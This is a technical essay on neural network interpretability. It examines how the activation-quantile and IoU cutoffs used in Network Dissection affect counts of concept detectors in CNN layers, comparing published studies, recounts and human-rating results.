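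In *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations*, O'Mahony, Nikolov and O'Sullivan (2024) looked at images that moderately activate an output unit. On a synthetic dataset, these images revealed confounding concepts, features that merely tend to occur with the class, which the maximal activations did not reveal. This can help explain why a classifier makes mistakes, but an artificial dataset with planted associations is an easy case.

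Language models show a similar separation. In *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025), a Llama neuron's activations for different news topics form roughly bell-shaped distributions with different means. The overlap between these distributions is limited for the neurons that matter most to a topic and greatest for those that matter least. So a neuron can respond to several topics at partly distinct activation strengths, and a single cutoff would hide this difference. It is unclear whether this applies to image networks, since these neurons process text.

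For counting detectors, the evidence favours a tight quantile. Default labels appear mainly where activations are weak, and a count that includes them doesn't distinguish a trained network from an untrained one. A tight count measures how many units have a nameable concept at their peak activations, but the labels are not a list of what the units do. "Horse detector" is a fair name for the invented unit's strongest responses, but the network may use the unit's response to brown just as much.

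### The cutoff in work since 2025

Researchers who build on Network Dissection now use either the top 0.5% of activations or several ranges found by clustering (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2026). In *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025), La Rosa and Gilpin kept the five clustered ranges and labelled 512 units of a ResNet18, again with formulas of up to three concepts. The average IoU fell from 0.219 in the weakest range to 0.070 in the strongest with human-drawn masks, and from 0.212 to 0.079 with masks drawn by a segmentation model. The pattern from 2023 therefore holds for more units and with both kinds of mask.

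The cutoff can also be tuned on units whose function is already known. Oikarinen and colleagues used such units, including those in a classifier's final layer, to compare scoring measures. For each measure that needs an activation cutoff, they chose the value that worked best on a random 5% of the units and tested it on the rest. Even with a tuned cutoff, IoU did less well than correlation, which uses the activation values directly. IoU averaged 0.81 and correlation 0.88, on a scale where 1 means that every correct label outscores every incorrect one. They suggest that reducing activations to yes or no loses information, and that it is "hard to find one binarization threshold" that suits all units. Final-layer units may be unusual, though, and most hidden units have no known function to tune against.

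*Human-like Content Analysis for Generative AI with Language-Grounded Sparse Encoders* (2025) uses interpretable units to describe and compare the output of image generators. Raising the activation threshold made the units fire less often and lowered all the resulting measurements. The lower values also separated the image generators more clearly. Comparisons between models can therefore depend on the threshold even when it is the same for every model.

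By contrast, Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, found that changing their threshold made almost no difference. They object to labelling low activations because they think it can give ambiguous interpretations. Their method first discards units without a clear preference, keeping a unit only if the 99th percentile of its activations divided by the median exceeds a threshold β. It then proposes concepts for the remaining units, generates new images of each concept, and checks how often these images push the unit into the top 1% of its usual activations. As β rose from 4 to 12, this success rate stayed between 85.6% and 86.3%, and two measures of label quality barely changed. Removing the selection step lowered the rate to 77.9%.

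This stability doesn't carry over to the activation quantile. β decides which units get a label, whereas the closest equivalent to the quantile is the top 1% used in the check, which Ji and colleagues kept fixed. Their scores are also averages over labels, so they can stay the same while the number of labelled units changes. A higher β can only remove units, so the count of interpretable units could fall considerably as β rises from 4 to 12 without affecting the reported quality.

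## How the IoU cutoff changes the count

Unlike the activation quantile, the IoU cutoff never changes a unit's label. Network Dissection picks a unit's best concept first and then compares that concept's score with the cutoff, so raising the cutoff can only remove units from the count and lowering it can only add them. At a cutoff of 0.06, the invented unit from the worked example stops being a car detector and doesn't become a detector of anything else, because its other scores are even lower.

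The number of unique detectors depends only on the best unit for each concept, because a concept stays in the count as long as one of its units passes. MIT CSAIL's report on a conv3 layer lists 101 detectors of 38 concepts. Ten of these units match the texture "grid", with scores from 0.12 down to 0.04, so grid would drop out only if the cutoff rose above 0.12. "Bus" has a single detector, listed at 0.04, and would drop out after only a small rise. Where many units share a concept, the number of unique detectors usually falls more slowly than the total number of detectors as the cutoff rises.

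### How many units score close to 0.04

How much a count moves depends on how many units have scores near the cutoff. La Rosa and colleagues give the mean and standard deviation of the best single-concept score in the last layer of several networks, at the usual quantile of 0.005:

| Network | Trained on | Concept annotations | Mean IoU | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | Places365 | ADE20K | 0.05 | 0.03 |
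| DenseNet161 | Places365 | ADE20K | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| AlexNet | Places365 | ADE20K | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| ResNet18 | Places365 | Pascal | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| ResNet18 | ImageNet | ADE20K | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| VGG16 | ImageNet | ADE20K | 0.03 | 0.02 |

Each row except the first is based on 50 randomly chosen units. Both sets of annotations have fewer concepts than Broden as a whole, so some units would probably score higher against all of Broden's concepts.

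In every row the cutoff of 0.04 lies within half a standard deviation of the mean, so it cuts through the bulk of the units. If scores were normally distributed, 31% of the AlexNet units would pass at 0.04, 16% at 0.05 and 50% at 0.03. For the ResNet18 in the first row the figures would be 63%, 50% and 75%. (Real scores are probably skewed, since they can't fall below zero, and the means are rounded, so these percentages are only an illustration.)

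Raising the cutoff from 0.04 to 0.05 halves the AlexNet count but removes only a fifth of the ResNet18 count. ResNet18 has a larger share of passing units at all three cutoffs, but its share is 1.5 times AlexNet's at 0.03, twice at 0.04 and about three times at 0.05. A claim that one network has "twice as many" interpretable units therefore depends much more on the cutoff than a claim that it has more.

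### A recount of one published layer

The conv3 report can be used to check this on real scores, because MIT CSAIL lists the best concept and the IoU of all 384 units, including those that failed. The scores are rounded to two decimals, so a listed 0.05 can be anything from 0.045 to 0.055. Counting all units listed at 0.05 or more therefore means using a cutoff of 0.045. The second column of the table gives these actual cutoffs.

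| Units counted | Actual cutoff | Detectors | Unique detectors | Texture detectors | Object detectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| listed at 0.03 or more | 0.025 | 181 | 57 | 89 | 68 |
| listed at 0.04 or more | 0.035 | 124 | 42 | 68 | 42 |
| the report's own count | 0.04 | 101 | 38 | 57 | 31 |
| listed at 0.05 or more | 0.045 | 84 | 33 | 50 | 25 |
| listed at 0.06 or more | 0.055 | 57 | 27 | 38 | 14 |
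| listed at 0.08 or more | 0.075 | 29 | 18 | 23 | 5 |
| listed at 0.10 or more | 0.095 | 13 | 9 | 13 | 0 |

Forty units, more than a tenth of the layer, have an IoU between 0.035 and 0.045. The report prints "0.04" next to all of them, but only 17 count as detectors. Units on either side of the cutoff have almost the same precision and recall.

The scores also have no gap that would suggest a natural cutoff. Lowering the cutoff from 0.055 in steps of 0.01 adds 27, then 40, then 57 units. A cutoff of exactly 0.05 would give between 57 and 84 detectors, and between 27 and 33 unique detectors.

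The number of unique detectors falls more slowly than the total, as expected. At 0.055 the layer has lost 44% of its detectors but only 29% of its concepts. Raising the cutoff from 0.04 to 0.045 removes 17 units but only five concepts (plant, bus, ball pit, paisley and a part called "top"), each of which had a single detector. The other 12 units matched concepts that still had a detector with a higher IoU. As the cutoff rises, losing a unit becomes more likely to remove a concept, because fewer concepts have more than one detector. The layer has 2.7 detectors per concept at 0.04 and 1.4 at 0.095.

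Lowering the cutoff has a similarly uneven effect. The 23 units just below 0.04 would add only four new concepts (building, bicycle, person and car), but the next 57 units below them would add another fifteen, including floor, ceiling and snow. Someone using a cutoff of 0.025 would conclude that the layer responds to a good deal of indoor and outdoor scenery, while someone using 0.095 would conclude that it detects only textures.

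A stricter cutoff also changes the mix of concepts. Texture detectors make up 56% of all detectors at a cutoff of 0.04, 79% at 0.075 and 100% at 0.095. This may partly reflect what a middle layer has learned, since textures are simpler than objects. But part of it probably comes from the scoring, because a unit that fires mostly on texture images is active over a larger share of their area, which makes a high IoU easier to reach. So the units that pass a stricter cutoff aren't necessarily the most interpretable ones.

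### Does the order of networks stay the same?

Bau and colleagues acknowledged in 2017 that different cutoffs give different counts, but wrote that "relative orderings remain stable" and called their qualitative results insensitive to the choice. Nearly all their conclusions are comparisons, so the arbitrary choice of 0.04 hardly affects them if the order of networks doesn't depend on the cutoff.

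But they don't show counts at other cutoffs, so a reader can't tell which cutoffs they tried or how close any two networks came to swapping ranks. A related plot in the longer account by Zhou and colleagues shows the average IoU for each object class against its number of detectors. It covers only two versions of ResNet-152, so it can't show how different architectures rank.

Changing the IoU cutoff can change which layer has more interpretable units. Suppose layer A has 60 units that score 0.05 and layer B has 40 units that score 0.12, while the rest of both layers scores 0.01. A leads by 60 to 40 at the usual cutoff, but B leads by 40 to 0 at a cutoff of 0.06. If each layer has 100 units, B also has the higher average score, 0.054 against 0.034. Which layer is more interpretable depends on whether many weak matches are worth more than fewer strong ones, and anyone who picks a cutoff answers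 that question, even if they give no reason for their answer.

It is hard for one layer to have more detectors than another at every IoU cutoff, especially when the layers differ in width. At a cutoff of zero, practically every unit counts as a detector, so the wider layer has more. If the narrower layer has more at 0.04, the order must reverse at some lower cutoff.

In the project's own reports, the IoU cutoff changes which layer has more detectors. At a cutoff of 0.04, conv5 has one more detector than the wider conv3 layer (102 against 101), but at 0.035 it has six fewer (118 against 124).

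The number of unique detectors is more stable in this case. Conv5 has 64 at the usual cutoff, and lowering the cutoff can't reduce that number. Conv3 reaches only 57 at 0.025, so conv5 leads throughout this range. Bau and colleagues ranked networks by unique detectors, so this supports their claim, though only for one pair of layers and cutoffs of 0.04 and below.

### The ranking of architectures

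Bau and colleagues ranked ResNet first by number of unique detectors, followed by VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. Zhou and colleagues added DenseNet, which came second. A different IoU cutoff is unlikely to put AlexNet above ResNet, because the gap between them is large and ResNet has many more detectors per concept.

*Quantifying Interpretations of Deep Visual Representations* (Zhou, Bau and Torralba, 2017) gives both counts for the last convolutional layer of four networks, at the usual quantile and cutoff. The counts include only units that match objects. The last column can be calculated from the other two.

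| Network | Trained on | Object detectors | Unique object detectors | Detectors per concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | ImageNet | 49 | 21 | 2.3 |
| AlexNet | Places | 81 | 40 | 2.0 |
| ResNet | ImageNet | 858 | 75 | 11.4 |
| ResNet | Places | 774 | 84 | 9.2 |

The AlexNet trained on Places would overtake the corresponding ResNet only if the ResNet lost more than half its 84 concepts while AlexNet lost almost none. The ResNet loses a concept only when every unit that matches it falls below the cutoff, and on average there are nine such units. Some concepts have many detectors and others only one, but AlexNet has far fewer spare units. The mean scores that La Rosa and colleagues measured are consistent with this, at 0.05 for a smaller ResNet and 0.03 for AlexNet.

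ResNet's lead over AlexNet is much smaller as a share of the layer. The ResNet layer has 2,048 units, so 38% of them are object detectors when the network is trained on Places, compared with 32% for AlexNet. Because many units score near 0.04, a modest change in the cutoff could close or widen this gap.

Which of the two ResNets ranks higher already depends on the count used. The one trained on ImageNet has more detectors (858 against 774), while the one trained on Places has more unique detectors (84 against 75). Zhou, Bau and Torralba conclude that training on Places produces more object detectors when the architecture is the same. This is true of both counts for AlexNet, but only of unique detectors for ResNet. The ResNet lead of nine concepts, 11% of 84, is also small. In the conv3 layer, raising the cutoff by just 0.005 removed 13% of the concepts. A higher cutoff would remove concepts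 from both ResNets, so their order might well stay the same, but the published counts aren't enough to tell.

The middle of the ranking is harder to judge. We can't tell from the counts at 0.04 alone whether DenseNet would stay ahead of VGG, or VGG ahead of GoogLeNet, at 0.03 or 0.06. A network is more likely to keep its lead if it has higher scores as well as more concepts, but the published rankings give only the concept counts.

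Comparisons between training methods could be more sensitive to the cutoff, because these methods produce different kinds of detectors. Bau and colleagues found that AlexNets trained without human labels, for example by solving jigsaw puzzles made from images, had many texture detectors but few object detectors. In the conv3 layer, a cutoff of 0.075 keeps 40% of the texture detectors and 16% of the object detectors. If last layers behaved similarly, a stricter cutoff would favour the networks trained without labels over an AlexNet trained to recognise scenes, which had the most unique detectors at 0.04. But object detectors are usually more developed in a last layer, so more of them may pass the stricter cutoff there, and the networks would have to be recounted to find out whether their order changes.

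### The rotation experiment

The 80% drop in unique detectors that Bau and colleagues found when they rotated an AlexNet layer also comes from counts at a single cutoff. It reflects how many concepts fall below 0.04, not how much worse the matches become. Suppose a rotation divided every conv3 score by 2.5 and left all the labels alone. (A real rotation would change many labels too.) A unit would then pass the usual cutoff of 0.04 only if its original score was above 0.10, and between five and nine of the 38 concepts would remain, a loss of 76% to 87%. At a cutoff of 0.025, the same rotation would reduce the number of concepts from 57 to between 22 and 27, a loss of 53% to 61%.

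The size of the drop therefore depends on the cutoff, even if the effect on the scores is the same. At a cutoff of zero, the drop could vanish, because every unit would count whether rotated or not, and only the variety of labels would matter. At a very high cutoff, neither layer would have any detectors. The direction of the result is less likely to depend on the cutoff. The drop was 80%, so for the rotated layer to match the original at a nearby cutoff, many concepts would have to score just below 0.04 after the rotation. Bau and colleagues also found that partial rotations progressively reduced the number of unique detectors, so the result is unlikely to be an accident of one particular rotation. This doesn't rule out an effect of the cutoff, since they used 0.04 for every rotation.

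A later experiment suggests that the conclusion depends more on the type of network than on the cutoff. In *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022) repeated the rotation with the same quantile and cutoff on three networks trained on ImageNet. They suspected that the ReLU made individual units different from mixtures of units, because it acts on each unit separately. The only invertible linear changes before a ReLU that have an equivalent linear change after it are reordering the units and multiplying each by a positive number. Without a ReLU at that point, there is less reason for concepts to line up with single units.

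The share of interpretable units fell with rotation in an ordinary ResNet-50, as it had in AlexNet. It stayed about the same in a ResNet-50 trained without the ReLU at the end of each block, and it rose in ConvNeXt, a newer design that also has no ReLU there. The cutoffs were identical in all three cases, so the 2017 finding is at least not true of all convolutional networks.

The cutoff still limits what one can infer from the rise in ConvNeXt. Godfrey and colleagues note that the two networks without the final ReLU have far fewer units that match a concept to begin with. The rise could mean that rotation produces some clearly better detectors, or that it moves many units from just below 0.04 to just above it. Only the first would suggest that concepts lie along directions other than single units. Counts at several cutoffs would help distinguish the two, because a rise of marginal units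 should disappear at 0.05 or 0.06.

### The cutoffs different groups use

Researchers have used the 0.04 cutoff well beyond the networks and images in Network Dissection. Studies that share this cutoff often differ in the activation quantile, the concept masks or even what they count.

| Source | Cutoffs | What it scores | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bau and colleagues, 2017 | quantile 0.005, IoU 0.04 | single units | 1,197, with most masks drawn by people |
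| Default settings of the later code | quantile 0.005, IoU 0.05 | single units | set by the user |
| Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020 | quantile 0.01, IoU 0.04 | single units | 1,825, with masks from a segmentation model |
| Chest X-ray study, 2021 | IoU 0.04 | single units | medical findings, with masks or boxes |
| Godfrey and colleagues, 2022 | quantile 0.005, IoU 0.04 | units and rotated units | Broden |
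| Study of learned directions, 2025 | IoU 0.04 | learned combinations of units | objects, scenes and four other kinds |

The later code's default cutoff of 0.05 would reduce the count for the conv3 layer from 101 to between 57 and 84. The code also computes a second score, the mutual information between the activation mask and the concept mask divided by their joint entropy, and requires it to exceed 0.01. If the activation mask covers exactly 0.5% of the scored pixels, this requirement excludes no additional units, because any unit with an IoU above 0.05 has a second score of at least 0.015. But if a unit's activation mask covers 4.5% of the texture images, an IoU of 0.05 with a texture of average size gives a second score of only about 0.006. The default settings can therefore reject texture detectors that the IoU cutoff alone would accept.

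In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) kept the IoU cutoff at 0.04 but doubled the quantile to 0.01. In the last convolutional layer of a VGG-16 trained on scenes, which has 512 units, they found detectors for 93 concepts: 51 objects, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. Because the quantile changed, a difference between this count and one from 2017 doesn't show that one network is more interpretable.

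One reason is the quantile, since doubling it makes colours much easier to match. Another is the 2020 list of concepts, which has no scenes or textures. A unit that would have matched a texture in 2017 must match another concept to be counted. The list also has many more parts, because the 2020 study divides each object into a top, bottom, left and right half and counts each half as an additional concept. The masks came from a segmentation model, a network that labels every pixel of an image, so its errors also affect the scores.

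An IoU cutoff of 0.10 would exclude one of the VGG-16 units in the 2020 study, which matches airplanes with an IoU of 0.09. Yet when Bau and colleagues used that unit's peak activation alone to tell two classes of airplane from other objects in ImageNet, a data set the network had never seen, its balanced accuracy was 85.6%.

*Towards Semantic Interpretation of Thoracic Disease and COVID-19 Diagnosis Models* (2021) applies an IoU cutoff of 0.04 to networks that diagnose chest X-rays. It acknowledges that the cutoff affects the number of detectors but argues that what matters is the comparison between models, much the same defence as in 2017. On that basis, it reports that training a network first on CheXpert, another collection of X-rays, increases both the number and the variety of detectors.

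An IoU of 0.04 means something different in that study, though. It averages the IoU over images, so a small nodule counts as much as a large area of fluid, whereas Network Dissection adds up the pixels from all images before dividing. Some findings are annotated with boxes, which include surrounding pixels where a unit that detects the finding wouldn't be expected to fire. The list of findings is also short, so a unit has far fewer chances of a lucky match than it has with 1,197 concepts. Some of these differences make 0.04 harder to reach and others may make it easier, so it is unclear whether the test is stricter overall.

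*Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025) reports 407 detectors of 269 concepts in a ResNet18, again at a cutoff of 0.04. That is 79% of the 512 candidates, about twice the 40% in the AlexNet conv5 report. But the candidates are directions, weighted combinations of units that the method learns, so we can infer little from the 407 about how many single units match a concept. Of the 269 concepts, 165 are scenes, compared with two of the 38 in the conv3 layer. A better comparison would be with the single units of the same ResNet18, scored on the same images at the same cutoffs.

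### Why there is no exchange rate between pairs

A count from one pair of cutoffs can't be converted to another, for example by assuming that a quantile of 0.01 raises all counts by the same percentage, because the two cutoffs interact with the size of the concept. In an invented example, one unit fires only on sky, which covers 20% of the scored pixels. Another unit matches a small object that covers 0.1%, and it fires on 25% of the object's pixels at a quantile of 0.005 and on 30% at 0.01.

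| Quantile and IoU cutoff | IoU for sky | IoU for the small object | Detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 and 0.04 | 0.025 | 0.043 | the small-object unit |
| 0.01 and 0.04 | 0.050 | 0.028 | the sky unit |
| 0.005 and 0.05 | 0.025 | 0.043 | none |

The first two pairs each give one detector, but they select different units. A layer with many units like the first would appear to gain detectors at the looser quantile, while a layer with many like the second would appear to lose them. Changing the quantile can therefore change which of two layers has more detectors, even if the IoU cutoff stays at 0.04.

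Only if two studies used the same quantile, concepts and masks can a recount from their saved scores put them on the same footing.

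## Whether anything justifies the usual values

In *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, Freiesleben (2023) calls the IoU cutoff of 0.04 surprisingly low and objects that Bau and colleagues don't explain it. Even the best units Bau and colleagues show reach an IoU of only about 0.3, which Freiesleben takes to mean that unit and concept match "only to 30%".

The overlap cutoff lacks an explanation. Bau and colleagues introduced it in 2017 as the value they use for their comparisons, and defended it only by saying that networks rank in the same order at other values. The activation quantile has slightly more justification. Zhou and colleagues wanted a small quantile to bring out narrow concepts, but that doesn't explain the choice of 0.005 in particular.

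It is harder to say whether 0.04 is too low, because IoU is stricter than everyday ideas of agreement. A unit whose precision and recall are both 46% has an IoU of only 0.3. Segmentation models are a better comparison. The model that Bau and colleagues used to draw concept masks in 2020 was trained on images with outlined objects, and its mean IoU was 0.234 for objects, 0.288 for parts and 0.542 for materials. The cutoff for a single unit is therefore about a sixth of this whole network's mean IoU for objects. The comparison somewhat favors the units, because each unit is scored on its best concept while the model's average includes its worst.

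The best reply to Freiesleben is that a small IoU can still be far above chance. At the usual quantile, an IoU of 0.04 is at least eight times what a randomly placed mask would score. But 0.02 would be at least four times chance and 0.06 at least twelve times, so this reply supports a wide range of cutoffs. Beating chance is also a weak requirement, because with Broden's tens of thousands of images, even a slight preference for a common concept can be statistically significant.

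Oikarinen and colleagues found that many common measures give the same score after massive changes to the concept labels, and that IoU was one of the few that passed their checks. This supports using IoU as a measure, but it doesn't justify any particular IoU cutoff for counting a unit as a detector.

Freiesleben also wrongly claims that only a small fraction of ResNet's units exceed 0.04. In the counts by Zhou, Bau and Torralba, object detectors alone make up about 40% of the layer. A more important objection is that IoU measures only whether a unit activates on instances of a concept. For Freiesleben, the unit represents that concept only if removing it also changes the concept's role in the network's predictions.

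### Do people accept the labels?

Bau and colleagues compared their labels for units in an AlexNet trained on Places205 with the judgments of raters paid through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Zhou and colleagues describe the procedure in more detail. In an earlier study, three people had written a short phrase about each unit's top image patches. New raters checked these phrases, and a unit counted as interpretable if they accepted its phrase.

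Raters then saw 15 images with the unit's strongest regions highlighted, together with either the human phrase or the label from Network Dissection. They judged, yes or no, whether the words described most of the highlighted regions, without knowing where the words came from.

| Layer | Interpretable units | Human phrases accepted | Network Dissection labels accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 57 of 96 | 82% | 37% |
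| conv2 | 126 of 256 | 76% | 56% |
| conv3 | 247 of 384 | 83% | 54% |
| conv4 | 258 of 384 | 82% | 59% |
| conv5 | 194 of 256 | 91% | 71% |

The method does best at conv5, where its labels come fairly close to the human phrases. Bau and colleagues attribute the poor result at conv1 to Broden, whose colours and textures describe only a minority of the units there well.

These results are good evidence that many of the labels are meaningful, but they don't show where the cutoff should be. The study selected units by whether a human phrase fitted them, not by their IoU, and it reports results by layer and kind of concept, so it doesn't show whether raters accept labels more often just above 0.04 than just below.

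A rough calculation suggests that the cutoff may even be too strict. At conv5, 71% of 194 units is about 138 accepted labels, but the conv5 layer in MIT CSAIL's report has only 102 detectors. If the layer in the human study had about as many, at least 36 of the accepted labels belonged to units below the cutoff. (This is uncertain, because the two networks may differ and the 71% may be an average over votes, not units.)

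The IoU cutoff of 0.04 could also produce the opposite error, counting units as detectors even though people couldn't describe them. The comparison leaves out the 62 conv5 units without an acceptable human phrase, and some of them may well exceed the cutoff.

The patches are also a favourable sample, since 15 images are at most 0.025% of Broden. In the rotation experiment, Zhou and colleagues found mixtures of units whose top patches looked like those of a consistent head detector, but whose IoU over the whole dataset indicated a weaker match. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) criticises this kind of test in general, because it shows whether a label fits a unit's strongest responses, but not whether the label fits the weaker ones or whether other images of the concept activate the unit.

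The results also differ by kind of concept. At conv5, raters accepted 75% of the method's labels for object units but only 39% for texture units, although they accepted 96% of the human phrases for the texture units. At conv3, they accepted 57% of the method's labels for objects and 42% for textures. In MIT CSAIL's conv3 layer, a strict IoU cutoff leaves only texture detectors. Raising the cutoff may therefore favour texture labels, which raters accepted less often than object labels.

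#### What a calibrating study would compare

To calibrate the cutoff, researchers would need to sample units across the whole range of IoU, including units far below 0.04 and units that people can't describe. They would show raters patches from all of a unit's activation mask, not just those with the strongest activations, and would replace some units' labels with another unit's label. They could then plot how often raters accept a unit's own label and how often they accept the substitute at each IoU.

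A cutoff of 0.04 would have support if acceptance of the real labels rose sharply around that value. If acceptance rose gradually, any cutoff would be a compromise between including bad labels and losing good ones. Colours, textures and objects would need separate curves, because the same IoU requires very different precision for each.

Such a study can be inexpensive. Oikarinen and colleagues had raters mark which images show a concept, then measured the correlation between these answers and a unit's activation over all kinds of images, not only those that activate it most. To save money, they showed mainly the images likely to affect the correlation most and corrected for this selection afterwards. Each label needed 90 images and two raters and cost $0.72. At that price, a layer of 256 units would cost about $184.

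Rater errors are a bigger problem. Even for clear concepts such as lizards, raters were wrong 13% of the time. If a concept appears in one of 100 images, raters with that error rate would wrongly mark about 13 of the other 99, so most of the marked images wouldn't show the concept.

Oikarinen and colleagues first compared methods automatically, with a model in place of the raters, and included only the five best in this human test. Network Dissection was not among them. On the last stage of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, its labels had an average correlation of 0.12, about half that of the best method. Oikarinen and colleagues think it probably scored low because Broden lacks concepts such as animal species, and that it might do better on lower layers or on networks trained on scenes.

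Even the best method's labels had an average correlation of only about 0.19 in the human test, so low scores are not unique to Network Dissection.

### Can a detector find its concept in new images?

A bus detector should help find buses in images that Network Dissection didn't use to label it. In *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) tested this for 49 units from three networks that Network Dissection had labelled as bus detectors. They used 100,000 ImageNet images, including 300 from three bus classes. The table shows the seven units from a VGG-16 trained on scenes. The hit rate is the share of bus images that activate the unit at all, and the false-alarm rate is the share of all other images that do.

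| IoU | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Buses among the 100 strongest images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 99% | 64% | 45 |
| 0.15 | 99% | 49% | 53 |
| 0.08 | 99% | 71% | 24 |
| 0.07 | 97% | 62% | 19 |
| 0.06 | 97% | 41% | 12 |
| 0.04 | 95% | 38% | 12 |
| 0.04 | 94% | 22% | 8 |

Across all 49 units, hit rates range from 94% to 100% and false-alarm rates from 22% to 97%. The VGG-16 unit with 53 buses among its strongest images also responds to nearly 49,000 images of other things. Gale and colleagues conclude that such units are poor object detectors. They suggest that a unit might reasonably be called an object detector if, at some activation threshold, it responds to most images of a class and most of the images it responds to belong to that class.

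One reply is that a unit may signal a concept reliably only when it activates strongly. Network Dissection ignores weak activations, so testing its labels at a threshold of zero isn't fair. *Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels* gives this some support, since false alarms fell steeply as the threshold rose. But the labels it tested came from a method other than Network Dissection.

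The last column of the table gives a fairer test, in which only the 100 strongest images pass the threshold. The best VGG-16 unit then has a hit rate of 18% and a false-alarm rate of 0.05%. It is right about half the time, compared with 0.3% for random picks, but it misses most buses. The weakest unit in the table is right only 8% of the time and finds 3% of the buses. The reply is therefore much stronger for units with a high IoU than for those near the cutoff.

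Judging a unit only by its strongest activations can also make it look more selective than it is. Gale and colleagues found an example in a later AlexNet layer that Network Dissection doesn't cover. Of the 60 images that activated the unit most strongly, 59 showed monarch butterflies. But those 59 were only 5% of the monarch butterfly images in the test, and some of the others didn't activate the unit at all.

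Grouping all 49 bus units by IoU shows how detection changes with the score:

| IoU | Units | Average number of buses among the 100 strongest images | Range | Units with no buses there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04–0.05 | 14 | 6 | 0–33 | 4 |
| 0.06–0.09 | 21 | 16 | 0–58 | 3 |
| 0.10 or more | 14 | 21 | 0–53 | 2 |

Units with a higher IoU are better detectors on average, but IoU doesn't reliably predict how well a single unit detects its concept. In a GoogLeNet trained on ImageNet, the bus unit with the highest IoU, 0.11, has no buses among the 100 images that activate it most, while another with an IoU of 0.08 has 58. The test includes no units below 0.04, so it can't show whether detection drops sharply below that value. The averages suggest that a cutoff of 0.06 or 0.10 would select better bus detectors.

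The verdict also depends on how rare the concept is. The airplane unit that Bau and colleagues tested in 2020 had a balanced accuracy of 85.6%, which sounds much better than Gale and colleagues' results. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of airplane images that a unit responds to and the share of other images that it doesn't respond to. Suppose both shares are 85.6% and 200 of 100,000 images show airplanes. The unit then responds to 171 airplane images and about 14,400 others, so only about 1% of its responses are correct. Its response is therefore poor evidence that a particular image shows an airplane, even though the unit separates airplanes from other objects well.

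### How many detectors appear without training?

A realistic baseline for chance has to come from untrained networks. If an untrained copy of a layer had half as many detectors as the trained layer at the usual cutoffs, those cutoffs would be too loose.

Bau and colleagues included an AlexNet with random weights among the networks they tested in 2017, but they don't state in the text of their paper how many of its units were interpretable. The default labels that La Rosa and colleagues found in untrained networks can't substitute for that count, because they come from ranges covering all of a unit's activations, not just the top 0.5%.

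A network with random weights probably has few detectors of objects and parts at the usual cutoffs, though the evidence is indirect. Bau and colleagues also dissected an AlexNet at different stages of training, and these detectors began to emerge only after about 10,000 training steps, each with 256 images. This may not hold for colours and textures, since even a random filter may respond to a colour or a simple pattern.

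Bau and colleagues also trained the same design from different random starting weights and found similar numbers of detectors and unique detectors. A few coincidences are therefore unlikely to explain the count, but a constant share of false detectors is still possible, because it would appear in every run.

The 80% drop after rotation leaves a fifth of the original count, which serves as another kind of randomised baseline. Zhou and colleagues again found a large drop when they repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two AlexNets. The baseline is probably higher than chance alone would produce, because a random mixture of trained units still contains what those units learned.

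With a published count for untrained networks, researchers could easily estimate what share of a trained layer's detectors could be there without any learning. If the trained layer had 100 detectors and untrained copies averaged 10, the share would be about a tenth. Researchers could repeat this comparison at several pairs of cutoffs and for each kind of concept.

### Does removing a detector affect the network?

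Freiesleben's second condition requires experiments that change the network. In their 2020 study, Bau and colleagues removed units from the last convolutional layer of a VGG-16 trained on scenes by setting the units' outputs to zero, without retraining the network. For each kind of scene, they ranked the layer's 512 units by how much removing each one reduced the network's accuracy at telling that scene from all others, where guessing would score 50%.

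| Units removed | Accuracy for ski resorts | Accuracy over all 365 scenes |
|---|---|---|
| none | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| the 20 most important for ski resorts | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| all except those 20 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Twenty units are therefore enough to recognise ski resorts almost as well as the whole layer does, and removing them leaves accuracy close to chance. The result was similar for other scenes. On average, removing a scene's 20 most important units reduced accuracy to 53.0%, while keeping only those 20 reduced it by 3.6 percentage points. The four most important units for ski resorts detect snow, mountains, houses and trees, and removing these four lowered accuracy to 64.0%.

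This is strong evidence that small groups of units matter for particular scenes, but it doesn't test the IoU cutoff, because Bau and colleagues chose the units by importance rather than IoU. They found that units among the four most important for many scenes tended to have a higher IoU than units important for one scene or none. But this is a trend across the layer, not a comparison of units above and below 0.04.

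Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) removed single units from an AlexNet's conv5 layer in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*. Removing a bed unit lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but lowered it by 23% for youth hostels and 15% for bedrooms. For more than half of the layer's units, removal lowered accuracy by over 10% for at least one kind of scene. Removing a random mixture of units lowered accuracy less for the worst-affected class, so the effect isn't just what any change to the layer would cause.

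Removing units with a higher IoU tended to reduce accuracy more on the worst-affected class, though this loss was more strongly related to class selectivity (how much more a unit activates for one class than for the others). In the same network, removing units with a higher IoU tended to reduce overall accuracy less. Whether these units are more important therefore depends on whether importance means the effect on a single class or on overall accuracy.

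Zhou and colleagues also tried to predict which class would lose the most accuracy when a unit was removed. Using the unit's IoU scores for all concepts, they were right 38.7% of the time, slightly more often than with class selectivity and far more often than by guessing among 365 classes. IoU scores therefore contain information about a unit's causal role. But they applied no IoU cutoff and used scores that Network Dissection discards when it keeps only the best concept.

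#### From single units to groups

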